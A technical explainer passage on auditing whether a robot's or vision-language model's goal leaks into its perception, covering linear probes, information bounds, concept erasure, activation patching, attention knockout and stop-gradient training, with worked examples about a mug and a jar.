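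Changing the prompt rarely helped. The average answer was 5.45 with the standard prompt and 5.20 when the prompt told the model to ignore prior knowledge and rely on the line's geometry. The average came close to the correct answer, at 1.35, only when the prompt stated that answer. The researchers also tried 390 preambles, such as ones that described the model as a sniper or a poet, or placed it in dense fog. None of the groups of preambles moved the average towards the correct dot. When the preambles were in the system message, the average rose from 5.52 to as much as 6.40, and the largest shift came from neutral descriptions such as drinking coffee on a Sunday. This would hardly count as penetration by Pylyshyn's definition, because drinking coffee has no logical connection with a lower dot. The preambles also gave the model no reason to prefer a particular dot, so the result doesn't show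 how it would respond to a goal.

All the behavioural results come from one picture, and the internal results come from one model. The correct answer was always "1", so an early preference for that digit could explain part of the lead in the middle layers. A preference for middle numbers could also explain much of Qwen's final error. A model that answered "fifth" to every question would be off by four dots from the top and six from the bottom, an average of 5, which is close to Qwen's average error of 4.91. This explanation doesn't fit GPT-5.5 Instant, which chose about the eighth dot from the top and between the second and third from the bottom. Watanabe and colleagues recommend using pictures in which the correct dot is in the middle.

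The two teams disagree about where such biases come from. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that VLMs learn general human biases from the way people describe images. Wang and Wang doubt that inherited human perception is the main cause, because people can be fooled in both directions while the models mostly erred in one. They blame training data that contains many genuine illusions and almost no altered ones. Under either explanation, much of the bias arises after the image encoder, so a test of the encoder alone would miss it.

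### Applying this to the mug and the jar

The auditor should compare the final object list and at least one earlier output, such as the encoder's activations or the detector's raw scores, under both goals. If the earlier output is the same but the lists differ, the goal must have affected a step between them. If both differ, the earlier change may have caused the later one, but the comparison alone doesn't prove it.

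Reversing the goal works like reversing the arrowheads. Suppose the auditor takes 100 frames that contain the jar and no mug, and runs each under "fetch the mug" and "fetch the jar". The module always calls the object either a mug or a jar. It answers "mug" 60 times under the first goal and "jar" 55 times under the second. Its answers match the goal in 115 of 200 runs, so the equivalent of D is 0.575. A module that always answered "mug" would get 0.5, even though every answer would be wrong.

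For the control, the auditor edits the jar out of each frame. If the module still reports a mug on 57 of the 100 frames under "fetch the mug", the equivalent of Δ is only 3 percentage points, and most of the reports don't depend on the jar. If it reports a mug on only 2, most of the reports depend on the jar, and the goal may be changing how the module interprets it. Some frames should also contain a real mug that looks like a jar, because otherwise a module that labeled every ambiguous object a jar would get a perfect score.

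Finally, the auditor should ask the module for physical facts, such as the object's height, the width of its opening and the number of handles, and ask separately which object looks most like a mug. If the measurements are accurate and stay the same under both goals while the label changes, the goal has probably changed only the naming. The auditor should check the measurements against the real object, since a model that recognises a common type of jar could simply report the usual height for that type.

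## Decoding goals from perception's internal activations

When a perception module's activations differ between two goals, the difference might carry the content of the goal or come from something trivial, such as the length of the instruction. An auditor with access to the activations can investigate with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the goal from them. If a probe can predict from the image tokens alone that someone asked for a mug, the goal has reached perception, even if the object list never changed.

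### Training the probe

Suppose the auditor has 1,000 recorded kitchen scenes and four goals: fetch the mug, the scissors, the sponge or the kettle. The auditor assigns a goal to each scene at random, because otherwise the probe could predict the usual goal from the room alone. The auditor then runs the module on every scene and saves the activations at each layer.

An audit of perception needs to probe the image tokens. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), probes identified the requested object almost perfectly in two robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, but they used the instruction tokens. Those tokens start out as the words of the instruction, so the result is weak evidence about perception. The image tokens should preferably be saved patch by patch, because averaging over the whole image could hide a change confined to the patches that show the requested object.

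The auditor should put all frames from a scene into either the training set or the test set. If frames from one recording appear in both, and all have the mug goal, the probe can memorise that the kitchen with blue tiles goes with "mug" and label the test frames correctly without finding any trace of the instruction.

A linear probe is the usual starting point. For activations h, it calculates a score for each goal g and converts the scores to probabilities:

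P(g | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

The auditor trains only the linear probe's weights W and bias b, leaving the perception module unchanged, and then trains a small neural network on the same activations. If the network predicts the goal clearly better than the linear probe on new scenes, the activations carry the goal in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

Training a separate probe for each layer shows where the goal enters. In a VLM whose encoder receives only pixels, probe accuracy should start at chance and rise only after image tokens have attended to the instruction. With 36 layers to choose from, the best score will be high partly by luck, so the auditor should use one set of scenes to choose the layer and another to report its accuracy.

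### Controls

The simplest control is to shuffle the goal labels, retrain the probe and check that accuracy falls to chance. The auditor should shuffle the labels of whole recordings, not single frames. That way, if frames from one kitchen recording are in both the training and test sets, the probe can memorise that recording's new label, and accuracy above chance will reveal the overlap.

A second control measures how much the probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict it. They called the difference in accuracy between the real task and this control task **selectivity**. An auditor could take 200 instructions, half for kitchen objects and half for garage tools, and give each a random label of 0 or 1. If a probe scores 90% on "kitchen or garage" and 86% on the random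 labels, it has probably learnt to recognise individual instructions rather than a general difference between kitchens and garages. Even so, 86% on new scenes would be a serious finding for an audit, because the probe could only reach it if the image tokens contained information about which instruction the module had received.

An image-only baseline measures how well a probe can predict the goal or plan from the image alone. The auditor trains the same kind of probe on activations from runs without an instruction. If goals are assigned at random, this probe should stay at chance. Planning signals are harder to isolate because the image can reveal them. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) describes probes on all 33 layers of OpenVLA for facts that include which object the robot should move towards next. A picture of an arm reaching for a bowl reveals much of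 that answer. Task progress, which the probes in *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) target, is often visible too. Only accuracy above the image-only baseline would suggest that the plan itself had reached perception.

Testing on new wordings and goals checks whether the probe has learnt more than surface features. A probe trained on "fetch the mug" should also work on "bring me the mug". Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, classified the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy from the late layers of five robot models. The types included an empty prompt and instructions such as "Move slowly", so a probe could do well by detecting length or style. A classifier with four fixed outputs can't identify a fifth goal. One solution is to train it to predict something that applies to any goal, such as whether a given image patch belongs to the requested object.

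The auditor should also test the whole procedure on cases where the answer is known. For example, if the question comes after the image under a causal mask, the image tokens can't receive information from it, so a probe that finds the question in them is faulty. Liu and colleagues' encoder provides a positive control in its adapted copy, which receives the instruction in every block, and a negative control in its unmodified copy, which never receives it.

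### Goals in the image tokens

The closest published experiment to such an audit is by Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*. They showed Qwen2.5-VL 7B pictures of three coloured shapes, each preceded by a question such as "What shapes are above the green square?" For each task, they trained linear probes on 1,000 images to detect whether the question referred to an object. Probe accuracy was near 50% in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late layers.

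They repeated the training with an empty prompt, a description of every object in the picture, and a description of three absent objects. All three controls stayed at chance in every layer, so neither the picture alone nor a mention of its objects was enough to predict the answer.

Song and colleagues also found that questions changed how strongly the image tokens represented colour and shape. "Focus on the shape of each object in the image" mainly strengthened the representation of shape, and asking about the front one of two overlapping objects strengthened that object's features. Features absent from the picture changed little, as one would hope if goals help perception without inventing objects. But the prompts didn't ask about anything absent, so the experiment didn't test for wishful seeing. The pictures were also very simple.

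Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, studied world action models, which predict future video as well as robot actions. They used 515 instructions in 256 simulated scenes, so the same picture appeared with different targets. They then trained probes to distinguish patches of the requested object from patches of other candidates. In a model that rarely followed instructions, probe accuracy averaged 51.5% across layers and types of activation. After the model was trained on examples that paired one scene with different instructions, probe accuracy averaged 77.5%, and the model's success rate on new scenes rose from about 11% to 48%.

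### From accuracy to bits

A probe's accuracy also gives a lower bound on how much information the activations H carry about the goal. Suppose a coin toss assigns "mug" or "scissors" to each of 400 test scenes, and the probe gets 300 right. There was 1 bit of uncertainty before, and a prediction that is right 75% of the time leaves at most h(0.75), where

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This gives

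I(G;H) ≥ 1 − h(0.75) = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits

The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy starts at about 71%, so a cautious auditor would claim a lower bound of only 0.13 bits. Because the goals are independent of the images, this bound also applies to I(G;H|X), the information the activations contain about the goal once the image is known.

The probe's probabilities give another bound:

I(G;H) ≥ H(G) − average of log₂(1 / probability given to the true goal)

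If the probe always gives its chosen goal a probability of 0.8, the average is 0.82 bits and the bound is 0.18. If it makes the same choices with a probability of 0.99, the average is 1.67 bits and the bound is −0.67, which is useless because information can't be negative. Overconfidence can therefore hide a real leak, so the auditor should use separate scenes to adjust the probabilities before calculating the bound.

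An upper bound on goal information is much harder to get, because a better probe might always find more. Safe upper bounds come from the system's design. A closed path carries zero bits, and an 8-bit field carries at most 8.

Estimators that use neural networks don't remove this difficulty. McAllester and Stratos (2020) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee a lower bound much above the logarithm of the number of samples. This limit hardly matters for 20 equally likely goals, because identifying one takes only 4.3 bits. For a detailed route, though, a low estimate may reflect the sample size.

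Mutual information can also make a trivial effect look large. If a deterministic module produces different activations for two equally likely goals on the same image, those activations identify the goal completely, so the mutual information is one bit. This is true even if the activations differ only in the last decimal place, for example because a longer prompt changed the rounding.

Xu and colleagues (2020) proposed a more practical quantity in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*. It measures how much the activations improve the best prediction that a chosen family of models can make:

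I_V(H → G) = (lowest average loss without H) − (lowest average loss with H)

Here V is the family, such as all linear probes, and the loss is the average in the second bound above. An encrypted message, for example, may contain a lot of information, but almost none of it is usable without the key. An auditor who reports usable information should name the family and ideally choose one that resembles the planner, since the planner might act on a leaked goal.

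### Using a language model as the reader

A probe can detect only what the auditor trained it to detect, but a language model might describe something unexpected in the activations, such as a goal left over from the previous task.

The simplest decoding method is the logit lens, which converts activations into words. *Revisit What You See* (2025) applied it to 173,173 vision tokens from 500 photographs. The results were diffuse and hard to interpret with the full vocabulary, but much clearer with a restricted set of related words. An auditor could restrict the vocabulary to the names of possible targets and check how often the requested target ranks first.

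Other methods describe activations in sentences. In *Beyond Intermediate States* (2025), researchers gave a language model a single visual token and asked it to describe the content. If even the most probable first word had a probability close to zero, they inferred that the token held no significant visual information. In *LatentQA* (2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. An auditor might ask a model trained this way, "What was the user looking for?"

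A fluent answer is weak evidence that the activations encode the goal, because a reader that detects a kitchen counter in them could guess "a mug" from general knowledge. The auditor should therefore score the reader's answers the same way as a probe's, using randomly assigned goals and an image-only baseline.

### Two mistakes in reading the results

Decodable information may have no effect on what the module does. Although Jiang and colleagues' probes identified the requested object almost perfectly, π0.5 went for that object in only 13.0% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 1.3%. Both models usually went for the object named in the scene's original instruction. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 96.7% of 30 trials, against a baseline of 86.7%. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that information about the state of a grid world was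 recoverable from the activations but didn't always guide the agent's actions. In an audit of perception, a goal could likewise be easy to decode from the image tokens without changing the object list.

Conversely, a failed probe does not show that the goal is absent. Ji and colleagues isolated the part of the image activations that changed with the instruction and amplified it in a model called OpenWAM. This raised success on one set of picking tasks from 3.8% to 53.0% without retraining. The weak signal must have been there already, even though probes on a model that rarely followed instructions had averaged close to chance. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments used different scenes and the probe figure is an average, so some layers may have done better.

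Their calculation explains how a linear probe can miss a signal. Take two objects, A and B, and subtract B's activations from A's. The result is U + I when the instruction names A and U − I when it names B, where I is the part that depends on the instruction and U is everything else. A linear probe with weights w identifies the target both times only if

w · I > |w · U|

At one layer of OpenWAM, the average I had a length of 3.4 and the average U had a length of 26.1, so differences between the objects could easily hide the effect of the instruction. An auditor can remove most of U by running each image under two goals and subtracting one set of activations from the other. A probe that has to distinguish "mug minus scissors" from "scissors minus mug" on new scenes may detect a leak that an ordinary probe would miss.

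The probe may also be in the wrong place. *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026) reports that probes for correct answers to document questions stayed near 50% on image tokens for most models and tasks, while probes on the last input token often did best. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) compares separate probes for the vision encoder, image tokens and text tokens by layer and position. An audit that probes only one of these places should limit its conclusion to that place.

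### Erasing the goal

To find out whether the module uses the goal, an auditor can remove it from the activations and let the module finish its work. This is called **concept erasure**. For two goals and a linear probe with weights w, the simplest version is

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

This removes the component of h along the probe's direction and leaves the rest unchanged. Grant and colleagues used such a projection to check whether the directions found by their probes for robot actions mattered causally. One projection may not be enough, since a new probe might find the goal in another direction. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) gives a formula that removes everything a linear classifier could use while changing the activations as little as possible.

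In the earlier invented test, a module reported 22 false mugs in 400 frames under "fetch the mug" and 6 under "fetch the scissors". Suppose erasing the goal from the image tokens reduces the 22 to 7 and leaves the 6 unchanged, while removing a random direction of the same size changes neither count. Then the module was probably using the goal information in its image tokens to report mugs.

The erasure could also have damaged the module's ability to recognise mugs, because the word "mug" and the sight of one may share a direction. The auditor should check that the module still finds real mugs as often as before. The auditor also has to erase the goal at every later layer, or the image tokens can pick it up again by attending to the instruction.

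If the module still outputs about 22 false mugs after the erasure, the goal may remain in a non-linear form, or it may affect the object list without passing through the image tokens.

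## Cutting and swapping connections inside the model

Erasing a goal from a module's activations works only as well as the probe that found it. An auditor with the model's weights and code can use two methods that don't need a probe. **Activation patching** copies activations from one run into another, and **attention knockout** blocks chosen attention connections. With either method, the auditor can test whether the goal affects the object list through the image tokens or by another route.

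### Swapping the image tokens

Suppose a VLM receives an instruction, then an image of the counter, then a fixed request to name the object beside the kettle, which is the ceramic jar. The auditor runs the image under two goals, g ("fetch the scissors") and g′ ("fetch the mug"), and the module is more likely to answer "mug" under g′. Three steps show how much of this effect passes through the image tokens:

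1. Run the image under g′ and save the image tokens' activations at every layer.
2. Run the same image under g, but replace the image tokens' activations at every layer with the saved ones.
3. Check whether the answer moves towards the one the module gave under g′.

In the second run, the instruction is still "fetch the scissors", so any movement towards "mug" must have come through the image tokens. The two instructions should have the same number of tokens, so that each saved activation goes back into the same position.

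A convenient score is s = log(P(mug) / P(jar)), which rises as "mug" becomes more likely relative to "jar". The normalised effect of the patch is

E = (s_patched − s_g) / (s_g′ − s_g)

An E of 0 means the patch had no effect, and an E of 1 means it had the same effect as changing the goal. If the score is −1.2 under g, 0.8 under g′ and 0.3 after the patch, E is 1.5 / 2.0, or 0.75. If "mug" and "jar" are the only possible answers, the probability of "mug" is 23% under g, 69% under g′ and 57% after the patch.

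The ratio is unreliable for images where the goal makes almost no difference, because the denominator is close to zero. Summing the numerators and denominators separately over all the images before dividing is safer. The auditor should also patch in the other direction, from g into g′. If the image tokens carry about three-quarters of the effect, this patch should remove about three-quarters of it. If the two estimates are far apart, the effect depends on how the image tokens combine with the text, and a single percentage can't describe it.

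Patching one layer at a time can help show where the goal enters. But as with erasure, later layers can undo the change, so measuring the total effect requires patching every layer.

Two controls test whether the patch works. Copying activations from a repeat run under g should leave the score unchanged, apart from noise. Copying them from a run on a picture with a real mug beside the kettle should make the module answer "mug". If it doesn't, the patch probably isn't affecting the answer.

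### When the two runs should match

If the image comes before the goal and the model has a causal mask, the image tokens' activations should be identical under g and g′, and swapping them should change nothing. This checks the inventory of paths. If the activations differ by more than rounding error, the goal may also be in the system message, the mask may not be causal, or the software may have reordered the inputs.

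Software sometimes changes the order of the inputs. In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) wanted to put the text before the video in two VLMs. This worked in Qwen2.5-VL, but LLaVA-OneVision's prompt template always moved the video back to the front. An auditor who checked only the input order in their own code would have been wrong about the order LLaVA-OneVision received.

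Even if the image activations match, the goal can still affect the object list through the text tokens that come after the image.

### Cutting the connection

Attention knockout adds entries to the model's attention mask. At layer ℓ, the output of attention is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M^ℓ) V

QKᵀ / √d contains a score for each pair of tokens, V contains the content that tokens pass on, and M^ℓ is the mask. Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, write the knockout as

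M^ℓ(i, j) = −∞ for all i in T, j in S and ℓ in L

The researcher blocks a set of target tokens, T, from attending to a set of source tokens, S, in a chosen set of layers, L, and leaves all other connections open. In a test of whether a goal reaches perception, S contains the instruction tokens and T contains the image tokens. L is often a window of neighbouring layers, which the researcher slides through the network to find where the connection matters.

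The order of i and j matters. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) reverses them in its printed formula. Taken literally, the formula would stop the image from attending to a question that comes later, which the causal mask already prevents. The paper reports large effects, so the code presumably blocked the right direction.

The source set also has to include every token that could contain information about the goal. For example, if the auditor blocks only "mug" in "Fetch the mug from the counter", information about the mug could still reach the image activations through "counter". To check that the cut is complete, the auditor can block all layers and compare the image activations under g and g′, which should be identical if the goals have the same length.

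Researchers usually measure the effect of a cut as the relative change in the probability of the model's original answer:

Δp = (p_cut − p_base) / p_base

For example, a fall from 0.80 to 0.56 is a change of −30%. An auditor should instead compare the effect of the goal with and without the cut. In the earlier invented test, there were 22 false mugs under "fetch the mug" and 6 under "fetch the scissors", a difference of 16. If the counts after the cut are 8 and 6, most of the goal's effect depended on attention from the image to the instruction. If they are 40 and 38, the difference has also shrunk to 2, but the result means little because the cut has badly damaged the module.

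### How visual evidence reaches the answer

Geva and colleagues developed attention knockout in 2023 to study how text-only language models recall facts. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues extended it to four VLMs from the LLaVA family. They used six types of question about photographs, averaging 920 examples each, and always put the image before the question. Stopping the last token, where the answer forms, from attending to the image made little difference for most types of question. Stopping it from attending to the question lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30%.

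Stopping the question tokens from attending to the image had the largest effect. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, doing this in the first few layers lowered the answer's probability by about 60% on average. Doing it around layer 10 lowered it by about 21% for four of the six question types. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues then separated the image patches that showed objects mentioned in the question from the other patches. The early drop came mainly from blocking attention to the other patches, and the later drop mainly from blocking attention to the mentioned objects.

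The question tokens therefore seem to receive information about the whole scene first, then about the parts relevant to the question. This way, a VLM can search an image for a mug without the word "mug" reaching the image tokens.

Suharitdamrong and colleagues found the same route in models that process video and sound. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-Omni 3B and multiple-choice questions about people speaking in videos. Information from the video and sound passed to the question tokens in the middle layers, and from there to the answer in the late layers. They also tried deleting the video, the sound and all of the question except the answer options once the transfer was complete. Accuracy on questions about what someone had said barely changed, from 50.25% to 49.75%.

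Testa and colleagues used 4,800 pairs of video descriptions, each with one correct description and one nearly identical false one. When they stopped all of the user's text from attending to the video, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell by 11.75 percentage points on questions about space and 15.5 points on questions about causes. Stopping the model's reply from attending to the video changed accuracy on either type by less than half a point. Most of the visual information entered through the two descriptions, and little came through the instruction to choose between them.

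Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, measured where the information about the answer is at each layer. They divided it into four parts:

I(V, L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S

V is the average activation of the image tokens, L is the average activation of the question tokens, and Y is the answer. R is the information about Y that is available from either V or L, U_V is available only from V, U_L only from L, and S only from the two together. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, U_V peaked in the first layers, and U_L made up about 82% of the total by the last layer. Although Wu and colleagues call U_L "language-unique", much of it may have come from the image, because the question tokens have attended to the image by then.

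The trend fits the knockout results, but the estimated amounts are doubtful. A choice between left and right carries at most 1 bit, yet the estimated total for questions of this kind was about 20 bits. The abstract also gives S as below 2%, whereas the averages in the results give nearly 6%. Wu and colleagues advise caution about the absolute values.

### Where instructions settle a conflict

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Anchor*, studied what happens when the evidence conflicts. They gave models an image and a passage of text that supported different answers, with an instruction about which one to use. To measure the effect of a cut, they considered only the probabilities of the two competing answers:

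I = sign(P̃(requested) − P(requested)) × KL(P ‖ P̃)

P and P̃ are the probabilities before and after the cut, and "requested" is the answer from the source the instruction named. The KL divergence measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. A negative I means the connection was helping the model use the requested source. An auditor could use "mug" and "jar" as the competing answers, so that changes in the probabilities of other words wouldn't affect the result.

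In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, the most important connections ran from the image and the passage to the instruction tokens. Early layers passed on both kinds of evidence without much preference, and later layers strengthened the requested kind. In over 95% of the examples where the model followed the instruction, the logit lens showed the requested answer ahead at the instruction tokens by the deeper layers.

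Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested whether the instruction tokens mattered only because they were close to the answer. They compared the words that named the source with nearby words about the format, such as a request for a one-word answer. Blocking the format words from attending to the evidence had little effect, so position alone doesn't explain the result.

The mug and jar case could involve a similar conflict. The image tokens might represent the jar correctly under both goals, while the later text tokens combine that evidence with an instruction that implies there is a mug. Patching the image tokens would then have no effect, even though the goal had changed the label.

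### The few tests from text to perception

All of these results concern information passing from perception to text. An audit has to test the opposite direction, which only two of the five studies did.

| Study | Connections blocked in the main tests | Layers blocked at once | Test from text to perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yadav and colleagues | Image to question; image and question to answer | 9 | None |
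| Suharitdamrong and colleagues | Video and sound to question and answer | 7 | Question to an image or sound that follows it |
| Wu and colleagues | Image to question | All | None |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Image and text passage to instruction and answer | 3 | None |
| Testa and colleagues | Video to question, descriptions and reply | All | Text to a video that follows it |

Testa and colleagues put the text before the video in Qwen2.5-VL and stopped the video tokens from attending to the text. This affected the model's preference between the two descriptions, but less than blocking the other direction had. The effect was clearest when they blocked the whole text, while blocking either description alone made only a marginal difference. The text-first order is unusual for this model, which may have affected the result.

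Suharitdamrong and colleagues' second experiment comes closer to an audit. The model had to match a sound to one of four images, or an image to one of four sounds. The prompt gave the four candidates first, then the question, then the single sound or image to match. Preventing this last item's tokens from attending to the question lowered the probability of the correct answer, while blocking the answer's direct attention to the question had negligible effect. The question therefore influenced the answer through the tokens of the sound or image being matched.

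This doesn't show that the question changed how the model perceived the image or sound. The last item's tokens may have only carried the question forward, much as question tokens carry visual information when the image comes first. An auditor who finds the same route in a robot should repeat the patching test with a question about a physical fact, such as the number of handles, to see whether the patch changes that answer as well as the label.

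Another limitation is that Zhang, Yadav and colleagues tested only questions that the models had answered correctly, as did Suharitdamrong and colleagues. Errors, such as a false mug, may arise in different parts of the network than correct answers do. For example, when a model preferred the false description in Testa and colleagues' questions about the order of events, it usually did so only in the late layers.

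### Why attention weights aren't enough

A high attention weight doesn't show that the information matters. Measuring how strongly the image tokens attend to the word "mug" is therefore easier than cutting the connection, but it's weaker evidence. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the last token's attention to the video rises sharply at layer 31. When Suharitdamrong and colleagues blocked that attention from layer 31 onwards, accuracy stayed at exactly 42.24%. Most of the attention had gone to a few "attention sinks", which are tokens that attract a lot of attention without passing on useful information.

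Attention weights can still help an auditor decide what to cut. Liu, Choi and colleagues ranked the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B by the attention between them and the text. When they blocked the text's access to the top 10%, performance on TextVQA fell by more than half. Performance stayed stable when they blocked up to 90% of the tokens, starting with the lowest-ranked.

### Damage from the cut itself

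Training doesn't prepare a model to run with missing connections. When a knockout sets some attention weights to zero, the softmax increases the others so that they still add up to 1. If 20% of an image token's attention had gone to the instruction, all its other weights would rise by a quarter. This disturbance might change the answer even if the model had never used the goal.

A control cut of the same size helps to distinguish the two. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used this control when blocking attention heads, the separate attention calculations that each layer runs in parallel. Blocking the 40 heads that seemed most important, about 5% of all heads, reduced how often the model followed an instruction to use the text by around 60 percentage points. Blocking 40 random heads had little effect. General test scores also stayed close to normal with 30 of the important heads blocked, going from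 63.1 to 63.3 on TextVQA and from 68.3 to 66.9 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For a goal-to-image cut, a suitable control is to block attention to an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

General damage is also an unlikely explanation when a cut makes the output more accurate. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) gave videos the wrong soundtracks and asked models to describe what they saw and heard. Qwen2.5-Omni's descriptions of the sound scored 60% on ordinary videos but 23% on the mismatched ones, where it often described sounds that the visible objects might have made. Blocking attention from the description to the picture, especially in the deeper layers, improved the model's descriptions of the sound. If cutting the connection from the goal to the image removes false reports of mugs and the module still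 finds the real ones, the goal was probably causing the false reports.

Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest patching as a complement to knockout because it can test the same routes under more normal conditions. Patching leaves every connection open and replaces activations in one run with those the model produced in another. The resulting combination might never occur naturally, but the mismatch should be small when the runs share an image and differ only in the name of one object.

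### Routes that replace each other

A cut with no effect doesn't prove that the model wasn't using the connection, because the information may reach the answer another way. Wu and colleagues blocked attention from the question to the image in every layer of LLaVA-1.6-7B. They predicted that U_V, S and the total would all rise as visual information got stuck in the image tokens and the model compensated. All three rose for only two of the six question types. For questions about left and right, U_V rose from 0.72 to 0.85 bits and the total from 23.2 to 25.2. For two other types, the total fell slightly, which Wu and colleagues attribute to information that the image and question share. Compensation is plausible, but it is hard to test when their explanation allows the total to either rise or fall.

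In Testa and colleagues' results, the effects of separate cuts don't add up to the effect of making them all at once. On questions about space, blocking the video from the instruction and from each of the two descriptions, one at a time, changed Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by a total of −7.6 points, while blocking the video from all the text at once changed accuracy by −11.75 points. In LLaVA-OneVision, the separate changes added up to −14.9 points, but the combined change was −10.6.

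The goal has two main routes to the output, one through the image tokens and one through the text that follows the image. An auditor should block them separately and then together. With both blocked in every layer, two goals of the same length should give the same output, apart from noise. If they don't, the goal is reaching the output by a path the auditor hasn't found.

### How many layers to cut

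Blocking a connection in only a few layers can miss its effect if the model also uses it in neighbouring layers. It also can't remove information that tokens have already received. If the image tokens receive the goal in layer 5, blocking the connection in layers 10 to 18 leaves that information in place. Blocking more layers removes more of the goal but disturbs the model more. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found similar trends with several window sizes, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that their results were robust to the choice. Neither team tested a goal-to-image connection, so an auditor should start by blocking it in every layer, then use windows of at least two sizes to find where the goal enters.

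The location may also depend on the task. Selvakumar and colleagues concluded that Qwen2.5-Omni 3B combines picture and sound in its deep layers. Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that the same model combines them much earlier, and suggested that the apparent activity in the deep layers might be due to attention sinks. That doesn't easily explain why the sound descriptions improved, since blocking tokens that carry no useful information shouldn't make the descriptions more accurate. But one team studied captions and the other multiple-choice answers, and Suharitdamrong and colleagues accept that the two tasks may use different routes in the late layers. So if a robot's perception module writes object lists, the auditor should run the cuts while it is doing that.

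## Goals that enter through training

Even if the perception module receives no goal at run time, the goals used in its training may still bias its output, whatever the instruction, as with the module trained mostly on fetching mugs. To check for this, the auditor has to find out how the developers trained the module.

### How a planning error changes perception

Suppose developers train the mug-fetching robot's perception module and planner together. Training tries to reduce a total error, or **loss**:

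L = L_perception + L_planning

Let θ be the perception module's weights, z its description of the scene and a the robot's action. The planning loss affects θ through

∂L_planning/∂θ = ∂L_planning/∂a × ∂a/∂z × ∂z/∂θ

The middle term measures how much the action depends on the description, and it is close to zero for anything the planner ignores. If steam from the kettle never affects the action, the planning loss does not train the module to describe it. If the robot fails whenever "mug" is missing from the list, the same loss pushes the module towards reporting mugs.

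Joint training can make a perception module's inventory less accurate by pushing it to report objects that probably aren't there. Suppose that missing a mug adds 5 to the loss and reporting one that isn't there adds 1. If an object has probability p of being a mug, leaving it out adds 5p on average and reporting it adds 1 − p. Reporting therefore gives the lower expected loss whenever p is above 1/6, whereas a module trained only for accuracy would report a mug only when p was above 1/2. If a strip of white ceramic behind the kettle has a 30% chance of being a mug, the jointly trained module lists it as one, even when someone has asked the robot to wipe the counter.

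### Planning-oriented driving

According to *ALN-P3* (2025), developers of driving software traditionally trained perception, prediction and planning separately, and a 2023 model called UniAD played a pivotal role in the move to joint training. UniAD combines all three tasks in one network. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) describes its perception and prediction modules as transformers linked by "task queries", which are sets of vectors that pass information from one module to the next. A final planner attends to this information and predicts the car's future positions.

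UniAD's designers argued that perception should serve planning rather than separate goals. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls this a conceptual turning point. The network still has recognisable parts for detection, tracking and mapping, so its diagram looks modular, but the planning objective helps shape them all.

*ALN-P3* reports that joint training significantly improved performance. For UniAD itself, the 2024 survey notes that the evidence came only from open-loop tests, which compare a planned path with a recorded drive without using the plan to steer the car.

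Some newer designs also let planning information reach perception at run time. *UniTeD* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) refines perception and planning together over repeated steps, with information passing in both directions. An audit of a model like that would need to check what happens at run time as well as in training.

### Where the stop-gradient goes

Developers can prevent a loss from changing chosen weights with a **stop-gradient**, written sg, which leaves a value unchanged but makes its derivative zero. Suppose z = w × x and a = v × z, with x = 1, w = 2 and v = 3, and the correct action is 5. The model outputs 6, so the squared error is 1, and its gradient is 4 for v and 6 for w. If a = v × sg(z) instead, the output and the gradient for v stay the same, but the gradient for w is 0, so the error can change only v.

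Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) applied this technique to π0 in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*. π0's movement generator, the action expert, starts with random weights, and the researchers were concerned that its early errors would damage what the VLM backbone had learnt from images and text. This concern is different from wishful seeing, but the technique controls the same route.

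The backbone and the action expert interact only through attention. Let b stand for the backbone's tokens and a for the action expert's. The attention weights form four blocks:

| | To backbone tokens | To action tokens |
|---|---|---|
| From backbone tokens | P_bb | 0 |
| From action tokens | P_ab | P_aa |

The zero means that the backbone can't attend to the unfinished actions. The method, called **knowledge insulation**, changes only the bottom row:

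1. To decide how much to attend to each backbone token, the action expert compares its queries with the backbone's keys, using Q_a · sg(K_b)ᵀ.
2. It then collects the content as P_ab · sg(V_b) + P_aa · V_a, where V_b and V_a are the values from the backbone and the action expert.
3. During training, errors in the movements adjust the action expert's weights, including those that produce Q_a, but stop at K_b and V_b.

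Both stop-gradients are necessary. With only the one on V_b, errors in the movements could still change the backbone through its keys.

The backbone has to learn about actions some other way, so Driess and colleagues also convert each movement into a sequence of discrete tokens and train the backbone to predict them as it predicts words. They think the stop-gradient makes sense only with this extra training. When they froze the backbone entirely, performance fell to 0%, because its features didn't contain enough of the information a robot needs.

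### Does insulation help?

Driess and colleagues tested the insulated model on putting household items in a drawer in an unfamiliar room, and it outperformed every alternative they tried. The same model without the stop-gradient had trouble following instructions. On table clearing, the original π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance.

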